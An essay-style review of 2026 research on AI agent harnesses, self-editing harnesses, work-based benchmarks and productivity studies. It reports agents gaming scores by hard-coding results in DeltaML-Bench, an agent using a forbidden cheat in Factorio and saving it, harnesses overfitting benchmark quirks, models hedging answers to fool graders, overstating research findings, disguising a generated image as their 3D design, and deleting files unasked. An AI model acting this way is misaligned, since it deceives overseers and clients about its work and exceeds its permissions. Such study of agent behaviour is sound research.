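It is unclear whether the elaborate search adds much. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two very simple methods on nine mathematical problems, at $20 per problem. One method, which asked the model for many independent programs and kept the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, did so on six. AlphaEvolve, which probably had a larger budget, was far ahead of the simple methods on one problem. It found 593 spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, while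 they found 438.

How people set up the problem could matter more than the search. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and the three other methods all improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482. That improvement was about twenty times as large, and no automatic loop had found it. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions.

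### Searching for a better harness

The second loop applies the same idea to the harness. A model attempts a set of tasks. A second model, or another copy of the same one, reads records of the failed attempts and edits the prompts, tools, memory or control code. If the first model sometimes submits an empty answer, for example, the edit might add a check that makes it try again. Software then reruns the tasks, and the system keeps the harness with the best score.

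Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, measured how well nine models can do the editing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash performed the tasks throughout, starting with a minimal seed harness. The editing model had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to improve it using 160 tasks, and 448 different tasks provided the final score. GPT-5.6 Sol did best:

| Tasks | Seed harness | GPT-5.6 Sol's harness | Human-built harnesses |
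|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Office work | 38.4 | 41.6 | 43.9 |
| General | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

Sol raised the score by 16.6 points and came within 1.2 points of the human-built harnesses, which differed for each type of task. Its editing cost more than $500 per run. GLM-5.2 gained 13.8 points, 2.8 fewer than Sol, for under $40.

Search tasks account for about 13 points of the 16.6-point gain. The seed harness could only run shell commands and submit an answer, and Sol added tools for searching the web and reading pages. Most of the gain came from adding something obviously missing, which can happen only once. Sol's lead over the human-built harness on general tasks is two tasks out of 64, in a single run. Huang and colleagues also kept only tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher, so the gains are probably larger than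 they would be on ordinary work.

### Learning the rules of a game

The largest gains have come on ARC-AGI-3, which scores how efficiently an agent works out and plays unfamiliar games. In *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps a rulebook of its current beliefs about a game, such as "a box stops at a wall", and translates it into a Python program that predicts the next screen. The program must reproduce all 4,096 cells of every screen seen so far before the agent may use it. A planner then uses the program to search for a route to the goal. The agent stops at the first wrong prediction and revises its rules.

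With Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, Memento 3 finished all 25 public games with the maximum score of 100, 59.3 points above the score Zhao and colleagues give for Opus 5 in the Standard harness. However, an earlier system whose code they started from had already reached 99.0. Memento 3 used 7,518 actions, 44% of the human figure. When Zhao and colleagues removed the written rulebook but kept the program and its checks, the agent still scored 100 on all three games they tried, though it needed 677 actions instead of 617.

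*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 30% to 95.5%, also on the public games. Prime Agent gives the model a Python session that stays open, saved memories and skills, and sub-agents that can message one another. The abstract does not name the model that scored 95.5%. The researchers used outside comparison scores because their own runs with Claude Code and Codex fell below the published results. The 65-point rise therefore does not isolate the effect of the harness. The 30% is close to the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored on the Semi-Private games. If it came from there, the comparison also mixes two sets of games.

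*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison on the same 25 games. Each model had 2,000 actions per game in a strong existing harness, which was either fixed or editable by the model during play. Editing raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. Opus reached only 59.3 when it could edit memory alone. The rest of its gain came with skills, tools and other edits, including programs the models wrote to compare screens or mark routes.

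Such self-editing doesn't have to be expensive. In *Continual Harness* (Feng, Karten and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.5% at a cost of $774, while the same model in another harness, Hermes, scored 8.3% at a cost of $5,674. Skills saved earlier produced 62% of the first agent's actions, whereas Hermes kept writing similar programs from scratch and almost never saved them.

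### Shortcuts and extra attempts

A harness can also score better by exploiting quirks of the benchmark or by using more computation. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, separated these effects. They ran the original harness with as much computation as the edited one used, and they ran the edited harness with its benchmark-specific shortcuts removed. This gives three parts:

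extra computation = original harness with the larger budget − original harness

overfitting = edited harness − edited harness without shortcuts

remainder = edited harness without shortcuts − original harness with the larger budget

A small Qwen model gained 27.1 points on SWE-bench Verified. Overfitting and extra computation each accounted for about 6 of those points, leaving about 15 from other sources.

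In the 21 combinations of model, benchmark and editing method that showed a clear gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. That leaves at most about a third as general improvement, and possibly less, because the researchers could remove only the shortcuts they found.

Some of the shortcuts were blatant. In a multiple-choice mathematics test, 21 of the 35 questions used for editing had an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. The option stating this was always the right answer. All three editing methods found the pattern. Two added an instruction to choose that option, and the third added code that identified it by its wording. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, editing turned one harness into a 503-line program that reached 100% without calling the language model. The program had a built-in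 list of where to look for objects such as tomatoes and soap.

Testing on new questions from the same benchmark does not reliably expose overfitting. With one edited harness, a tiny model correctly answered all 53 new mathematics questions that contained the telltale option, but only 22 of the 71 that did not. Overfitting was much less common on SWE-bench Verified, although two of the harnesses that improved there did worse than the original on new tasks.

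Wang, Zhu and colleagues also found a case in which editing the harness did not help. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they gave three models the same budget for five attempts or five rounds of harness editing, without access to the tests that check the answers. The average scores were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% |
| Five attempts, with the model choosing the best | 72.3% |
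| Five rounds of harness editing | 67.4% |

In a further experiment, the editing process could use test results from 45 tasks, and another 10 tasks were used to choose the best version. The average score on the remaining 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after editing. The researchers suggest that a shell and a basic prompt are already enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks that these models can solve. The games leave more room for improvement and give the agent detailed feedback as it plays.

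Prime Agent had a similar null result. When three models tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model, the choice of harness had little effect on their best results compared with the noise.

Noise can also make a useless change look like progress. Gideoni and colleagues tested automatically designed harnesses on AIME mathematics problems. Each candidate had only a few trial runs, so the search tended to select lucky ones. The selected harnesses' scores fell on new problems, and a simple majority vote over several answers did better than they did.

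### When agents game the score

Systems that search for solutions and systems that rewrite their own harness both depend on a scorer that rewards the right thing. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) tests whether agents can improve on the published results of 48 machine-learning projects. It compares a simple harness, Modular, with ARG, which explores several lines of work, keeps the promising ones and reviews its failures. Each agent had four attempts of up to six hours, or two of up to twelve.

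| Model and time limit | Success, Modular | Success, ARG | Runs gaming the score, Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 6 hours | 9.4% | 33.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5, 12 hours | 15.6% | 49.0% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 6 hours | 24.5% | 30.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 12 hours | 22.9% | 19.8% | 47.9% |

Gaming here means faking an improvement, for instance by writing the desired result into the code. The checks found none in the ARG runs. Gaming cannot explain the whole difference for GPT-5, because Modular would have reached only about 20% even if every run flagged for gaming at six hours had succeeded honestly. ARG also used fewer tokens per run with GPT-5, 10.3 million compared with Modular's 11.2 million. With Claude, ARG used 9.0 million tokens at six hours compared with Modular's 1.1 million, and at twelve hours it did slightly worse than Modular. Moukpe and colleagues did not test ARG's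 parts separately, so they can't say which one raised GPT-5's score or why the ARG runs showed no gaming.

A harness with memory can make cheating worse by preserving it. In the factory-building game Factorio, Prime Agent found a command that put resources directly into its machines. It used the command despite regular reminders not to cheat, then saved the method as a skill for later use.

A scorer can also give misleading results without any cheating. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to design monitors for Gemini, and the gains on separate test data were smaller than the gains on the measure AlphaEvolve was optimising. They had to examine why the two differed, change the set-up and run the search again. Feedback in ARC-AGI-3 is unusually dependable because each prediction can be checked against the next screen. Much office work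 has no comparable check, which may be one reason editing helped so little on Evo-Bench's office tasks.

### Transfer to other models and tasks

A few edited harnesses do carry over to other models. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.2% with a harness that offered only a command line and 73.6% with one that had been developed with GPT-5.4 and then frozen. Both scores are on tasks not used in the editing. The gain is modest, but it suggests that some of the edits were useful to more than one model.

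Evo-Bench's evidence on transfer is weaker than it looks, because Huang and colleagues appear to have repeated the editing for each of the three models that performed the tasks. The gains with all three show that the editing process works with several models, but not that a finished harness does. Qwen3.7-Max's edits also did some harm, cutting GLM-5.2's score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9 even as they raised its overall score from 38.0 to 42.7.

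How well an edited harness transfers to another benchmark depends on the editing method. *Harmony Harness* (2026) compares two methods on two tests of secure programming, BaxBench and SecRepoBench. Harnesses from Meta-Harness, an existing method, scored below the original harness when moved from either test to the other. Harmony Harness, which stores general lessons separately from benchmark-specific fixes and moves only the general lessons, improved the score by 14.2 points in one direction and 23.3 in the other. *TransHarness* (2026) goes further to avoid overfitting by editing the harness on an independent set of tasks and freezing it before testing it on the target benchmarks.

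### One gain or continuing improvement

Most of these systems do not improve the part that makes the improvements. Evo-Bench keeps the editing model's own harness fixed, so a better harness for DeepSeek-V4-Flash does not help GPT-5.6 Sol write the next version. Memento 3 comes closer to doing so, because better rules lead it to more useful experiments, which lead to better rules, but it improves its knowledge of only that particular game. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) has GPT-5.6 Sol edit the source code that runs it, so each edit can affect how it makes the next one.

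Even a closed loop can run out of improvements. If the first round adds g points and each later round adds r times as much as the one before, with r below 1, the total can never exceed

g / (1 − r)

If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before (r = 0.5), the total gain can't exceed 20 points, however long the loop runs. In Evo-Bench, several models found good changes early and then made harmful ones, which is some sign of diminishing returns. But both models that Huang and colleagues tested with different time budgets scored higher with 48 hours than with 24.

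A direct test would have the same model improve harnesses for new kinds of tasks, once while running in its original harness and once while running in the version it had improved, at equal cost. The gains would compound if the model produced better harnesses when running in the improved version, and if the same happened with each successor over several rounds. Even a large gain would be a one-time improvement if the new harness only helped the model solve the original tasks.

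Karten and colleagues point out that records of an agent's work can also be used to train later models. They expect training models and harnesses together to become the main source of new abilities on long tasks. Each cycle would change the model's weights, so the gains would no longer come from changing only the software around a fixed model.

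## Tests built from paid work

Since late 2025, researchers have built several tests from jobs done for paying clients. A high score on games, exam questions or bug repairs does not show that an agent could finish such a job. The best published scores on three of the best-known tests have risen quickly, but still range from about 16% on one to 88% on another.

### From jobs to tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in which people work mostly on computers, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned examples of their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take a person about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list. Experts in the same occupation compare the model's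 work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour, and two experts agree only 71% of the time.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on whole projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly through the hiring website Upwork. The 240 projects include product designs, animated videos and architectural plans. They took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5. Three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. The researchers left out content writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects, so the test is harder for AI than online freelance work in general.

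To build the APEX-Agents test, the company Mercor had bankers, consultants and lawyers act out client projects for five to ten days. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes the 33 simulated offices that resulted, which contain an average of 166 files each. A typical task is to calculate a financial ratio from figures in two files, and experts estimated that the tasks take just under two hours on average. A language model grades the answer against a short list of criteria, and the agent passes only if its answer meets all of them.

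*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers 55 fields of professional work, and more than 250 industry experts contributed to it. Its tasks include laying out a circuit board and calculating legal fees from a billing register. Ordinary software grades each result against a hidden reference answer.

The latest scores below come from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*.

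| Test | Early result | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 88.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (Manus, 2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| APEX-Agents | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Agents' Last Exam | below 1% on average on the hardest tasks (June 2026) | 45.9% on 122 public tasks (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

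The two columns are not fully comparable. Mercor ran GDPval's public tasks itself, so its 88.3% may not match what OpenAI's own graders would have found. Opus 5.5 scored 75.8% on a version to which Mercor added 132 new tasks. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have trained their models on work similar to the public tasks.

Mercor also revised APEX-Agents in September, keeping 240 of the original 480 tasks and making sure each had one correct answer (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, 2026). In June, the top score on the original tasks was 49.6% (Mercor, *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*, 2026). The revision raised scores overall, so better models account for only part of the rise from 49.6% to 84.2%.

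The Remote Labor Index score of 16.1% is several months old. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported it in July, and the newest model listed in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is Fable 5. Today's best models would probably do better.

### The tools and harnesses behind the scores

In the original GDPval tests, OpenAI's models could search the web and run code, while Claude worked in its ordinary web app. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-5's results with a new prompt, telling it to turn each document into images, look at every page and fix any faults before submitting. GPT-5 then inspected its work this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs vanished, and the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

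GPT-5's win rate against the professionals rose by 5 percentage points with no change to its weights. The new prompt may not account for the whole gain, because the researchers also let the model fetch data from the web and had a second copy of GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts.

Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 in two harnesses for the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5 completed four projects (1.7%) when it worked from a command line with tools for generating images, speech and video, and two (0.8%) when it operated a desktop by mouse and keyboard. These counts are too small to show which harness was better.

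The 2026 update changed far more. The Center for AI Safety ran Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and gave them a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a graphics processor where needed. It also added a critic, a separate agent that opens each product, checks it against the client's brief and sends it back for revision. The testers found that the critic improved results, because the working agents tended to overrate their own work. But they introduced these changes together with three new models, so the results don't show how much of the rise from about 4% to 15.8% came from the harness and how much from the models.

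Two results suggest that the model mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in the new set-up, and Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high (15.8% against 8.3%), although it had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 to cover its higher prices. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 completed under 4% of the projects, even though the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software before running it.

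Vidgen and colleagues ran every model in the same ReAct harness, with 63 tools for documents, spreadsheets, email and so on, but no web search. This makes the models easier to compare but doesn't show how much the tools add. Brand and Burnham suspect that the harness limited the models, because many of the tools only wrap well-known Python programs that a model could use directly.

The September revision offers some evidence on retrieval. Mercor put details that settle unclear points into the simulated offices' emails and other files, and told the models to look for them. Kimi K3 searched the messages in only about 15% of its runs, but its pass rate on a task was 29.7% higher when it did. For Claude Fable 5.1, the difference was 24.3%. The models chose when to search, so runs with a search may have differed in other ways. Still, the comparison suggests that some failures came from not looking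 for available information.

In Agents' Last Exam, most models ran in only one harness, often their maker's own. The exception, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, ran in two well-developed harnesses, Codex and Claude Code, and passed 29.5% of the tasks in each.

Like OSWorld 2.0, these tests can't measure what tools add compared with having none, because a model without tools could do little of the work.

### When most of the work is right

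Agents' Last Exam reports both the share of tasks an agent fully completes and an average score that includes partial credit. Gemini 4 Carbon fully completed 45.9% of the tasks but earned 77.4% of the credit. If a completed task earns full credit, the tasks it failed earned an average of

(77.4 − 45.9) / (100 − 45.9) = 58%

Harness-Bench had a similar gap. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but a client may get little from a product that is 58% right. If a lawyer's bill contains one wrong entry, the total is wrong, and someone has to check the entries to find the mistake.

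Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what this checking does to the time saved. Suppose a worker tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole job by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R the time for review, w the chance that the result is good enough, and H the time the job takes by hand. On GDPval's public tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and succeeded 39% of the time, which gives 360 minutes. The model worked 90 times as fast as a person, but using it made the job only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, the worker would have needed about 464 minutes, an hour more than without AI.

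If w rose to 0.88 and nothing else changed, the expected time would fall to 162 minutes, two-thirds of it spent on reviewing. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes the worker throws away every failed draft. When other experts re-examined the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker.

Remote Labor Index failures were often much worse. In the first round, evaluators found that 45.6% of the products were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% contained corrupted files (a product could have several faults). The failures included a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

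Newer models make subtler mistakes that take longer to find. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it delivered. The picture was supposed to show the model's own 3D design, but that design was crude and misshapen, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%.

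Agents can also earn credit without committing to one answer. In July 2026, Mercor noticed that models were giving several answers to APEX-Agents questions because the grader checked only whether the correct one was among them. A banker who has to put one valuation in a report can't do this. The revised test gives no credit for a criterion met this way. This rule lowered some older models' scores by more than 20 points but did not lower those of most new frontier models.

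### How errors add up over many steps

An agent has more chances to fail on a longer job. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one error ruins the job, the chance of completing it is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 69-step job about half the time and a 100-step job only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366).

The calculation assumes that an error is permanent, but agents can notice and repair mistakes. A coding agent that breaks a program may see a test fail and undo its last change. The steps are then no longer independent, because later steps can correct earlier ones. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm, the chance of finishing is roughly

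(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

If each step has a 99% chance of success (p) and 90% of errors are repaired (r), a 100-step job succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 37% without repairs. Repairing errors can therefore help as much as making one-tenth as many.

Models won less often on GDPval tasks that take people longer, but their success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as human working time increased. A model can finish some work in minutes that takes a professional hours, such as certain kinds of digital art, yet may fail at quick jobs such as transcribing music. Human hours are a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes, so neither result tests the formula directly.

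Repeated runs show more clearly how far errors are from independent. Vidgen and colleagues gave each agent eight attempts at every task. Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0% of the time on average. If every task had carried the same 24% chance on every attempt, the results would have looked very different:

| Result over eight attempts | With a 24% chance on every task | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| At least one pass | 88.9% | 36.7% |
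| Eight passes | 0.001% | 13.4% |

The agent never solved 63.3% of the tasks, always solved 13.4%, and solved the other 23.3% on some attempts but not others. Much of its failure therefore came from tasks it could rarely or never do with these tools, rather than from occasional slips.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency between runs separately from predictability and robustness. Consistency matters because if an agent always succeeds on the same 70% of jobs, a manager can leave those jobs to it, but if it fails on a different 30% each week, someone has to check everything.

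Newer models are more consistent, but not yet dependable. In the revised APEX-Agents, GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. Bennett and colleagues found that models sometimes resolved an unclear request by searching the messages in one run, but did not look for the information in another. A harness could fix some of this inconsistency by requiring the search every time.

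Harnesses can also make repairs more likely, as OpenAI's page-checking prompt and the Center for AI Safety's critic both did. But checking doesn't guarantee a repair. With the new prompt, GPT-5 looked at its work in 97% of runs, yet 64% of its PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors. Other errors are hard to undo. In 36 of the 30,720 original APEX-Agents runs, an agent deleted files without being asked. A harness can prevent such damage by keeping backups or refusing the command.

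### Research as a kind of work

The tests so far require products that a professional already knows how to make. A researcher also has to decide what is worth trying and whether the result means anything. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, but they show that an agent can finish a project without producing research that experts accept.

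Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) set a more measurable goal. Two models had to invent an AI training method as good as a recent one designed by humans, which they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups.

Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task either. They already knew of the human method, so Epoch AI's test can't separate the benefit of that knowledge from that of a stronger model. Retrieval could give an older model the same knowledge once the method was published. But the test was meant to measure whether a model could find an idea that nobody had published, and retrieval could not have supplied one.

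### What the tests leave out

GDPval's requests explain in detail what the expert wants. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried shorter versions, averaging 42% of the original length, that left out details such as where to find the data or how to format the product. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Search can supply missing details that are in a company's files or messages, as it did in the revised APEX-Agents, but not those the client hasn't decided yet.

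The three tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed (GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents) each give the agent one request and grade one result. Real clients see a draft and change their minds. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to a client or working in a team. An email or chat tool would let an agent ask questions and receive new instructions, and a memory file could record what the client had decided. The agent would still have to judge when to ask and when a change affects work it has already done. Some newer tests include part of this exchange. In RedlineBench, for example, models negotiate contracts over four turns. The best RedlineBench score on Mercor's list is 49.5%.

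GDPval also leaves out work that needs private data, a company's own software or unwritten knowledge. Developers can connect an agent to the software and data if the company gives permission. Unwritten knowledge is harder to provide because no search will find it until someone records it. For example, an experienced employee may know that one customer always pays late, or that a certain supplier's figures need checking. Companies can write some of this knowledge into skills, but employees first have to notice that they have it.

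Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who said their core work took up 47% of their time and meetings, messages and administration another 38%. Agents can help with some of that other work too, but the APEX-Agents tasks were based on the core work. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even perfect scores on these tests would change jobs more than replace them, with people spending more of their day planning, delegating and checking.

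An employer also has to decide who is responsible for mistakes. In the GDPval study, experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures to be catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. The calculation of time saved doesn't include the cost of such errors, and one of them could cancel the savings from many successful tasks. Logs in a harness can show what went wrong, and approval steps can stop some actions in time, but who pays for the damage depends on contracts, insurance and the law.

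None of these tests includes physical work. Patwardhan and colleagues counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, could be done on a computer, so the chosen occupations can still involve a good deal of physical work that the test leaves out. The test excludes jobs such as plumbing altogether. Retrieval can find the right manual for a repair worker, but a person or a robot still has to make the repair.

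## Field experiments, usage records and employment data

A test measures whether an agent can finish a job that someone has already defined. In a real workplace, people decide which jobs to give it, correct it as it works and often do part of the job themselves. To measure AI's effect there, researchers compare people working with and without it, record what they use it for, and look for changes in employment and output.

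### Workers with and without AI

In one of the first large studies, *Generative AI at Work* (2023), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 customer support workers while a software company gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant used a model from the GPT-3 family. It read each customer's messages and suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the worker could use or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled workers resolved 34% more, while the most experienced gained little.

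The gradual introduction let the economists compare workers who had the assistant with similar workers still waiting for it. But they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the model, because the assistant had also been trained on the company's chats and could point workers to company documents. Both additions would help newcomers most, since experienced workers already know what the chats and documents contain.

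*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 96 Google software engineers. AI features cut the time for a complex task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. But the researchers set the task, and programmers usually work on code they know.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested AI tools on real work. The nonprofit METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 bugs to fix and features to add, which took them about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could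 use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers defined the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

and adjusted it for the forecast difficulty of each task. Because the developers chose the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or by splitting one task into several. Studies that count lines of code or finished changes have that weakness.

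AI made the developers take 19% longer to finish their tasks. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. For a task that takes two hours without AI, this would mean taking 143 minutes and believing it had taken 96.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of the causes were specific to this setting, where the developers knew their projects extremely well and the standards for accepting code were high. They also thought that better prompts or a better harness might have produced a speedup with the same models. The trial can't test that, because it only compared working with AI tools to working without them. Its 16 participants are also too few to represent programmers in general.

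### Why newer trials are harder to run

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when developers had begun to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these changes in the time taken:

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
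| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so chance could explain either speedup. More fundamentally, METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

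This kind of selection can hide most of a gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. The average saving is 34%. If the developer withholds the three tasks with the 90% saving, the experiment measures a saving of only 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work. Time became harder to measure too, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks AI probably sped up these developers by early 2026, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much. Even reliable data would not have separated the effect of the model from that of the harness, since both had changed since the first trial.

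Surveys don't require recruiting people to work without AI, and they produce much larger estimates of productivity gains. In July 2026, METR cited self-reported gains of about two times in its own survey and about four times among Anthropic's staff, but urged caution about both. Developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

METR therefore proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people achieve more than the agent for the same money. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where making training another 1% faster costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found only random variation that looked like progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements and then stopped making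 progress.

METR's harness probably wasted money because it gave the agents constant access to expensive processors. METR expects a better harness would achieve the same improvements for less money but would be unlikely to raise the best speed the agents reached. The experiment covers only agents working alone on a problem with an exact score, so it provides little evidence about how a researcher would do when working with an agent.

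### Agents inside one company

Companies can also follow their own employees as they adopt agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues did this in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), at a company that had already reorganised much of its work around its own models. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, the study mainly compares 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not during the same period. The adopters produced much more code afterwards.

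The study followed the same engineers over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between them, such as skill, but it was not a randomized experiment. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* notes that engineers may have adopted agents just as they began more ambitious projects. They might then have written more code even without the agents.

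Output per employee also rose outside engineering. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code changes per engineer grew by a factor of 5.1, contracts processed per legal employee by 3.1, deals closed per salesperson by 1.7 and invoices processed per accounts employee by 1.4. Anthropic released new models during those months, so the growth reflects both better models and wider use of agents. Some of it may have other causes, since salespeople close more deals when more customers want the product. The value of the code may not have grown as much as its volume, although the researchers found no difference between human and agent code in several signs of later correction or deletion.

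By August, agents that employees directed were running for about six hours for every hour the employees worked. This counts the agents' running time, not how much work they did. Ten sub-agents that each run for an hour add ten hours, even if one could have done the job alone.

People had become the limit on how much the agents could do. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for someone to respond. If the waiting stays the same, a model that works twice as fast would shorten a ten-hour session by only one hour. Employees outside the technical departments would need about half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote. Setting up, directing and monitoring agents grew from 10% of sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

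Wilmers and colleagues think Anthropic's experience may be an early sign of what other companies will see. But Anthropic is a very unusual workplace, because its staff build the models and its business depends on selling them.

Epoch AI found similar evidence in the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced developer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, the estimates for one contributor's changes added up to more than 24 hours. However, some of those changes may have taken several days to prepare, and developers might not have made others at all without AI. The method also depends on the models' estimates being accurate.

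### Which tools people connect to agents

Records of use cover many more people than any experiment. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026 through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which only read data (such as searching for a concert ticket); reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent (such as sending a payment).

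Action tools make up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Much of the growth came from general tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. Tools for software and other IT work make up 67% of published tools and 90% of downloads. Tools for business management, finance and customer service are the next largest group, with 18% of published tools and about 5% of downloads.

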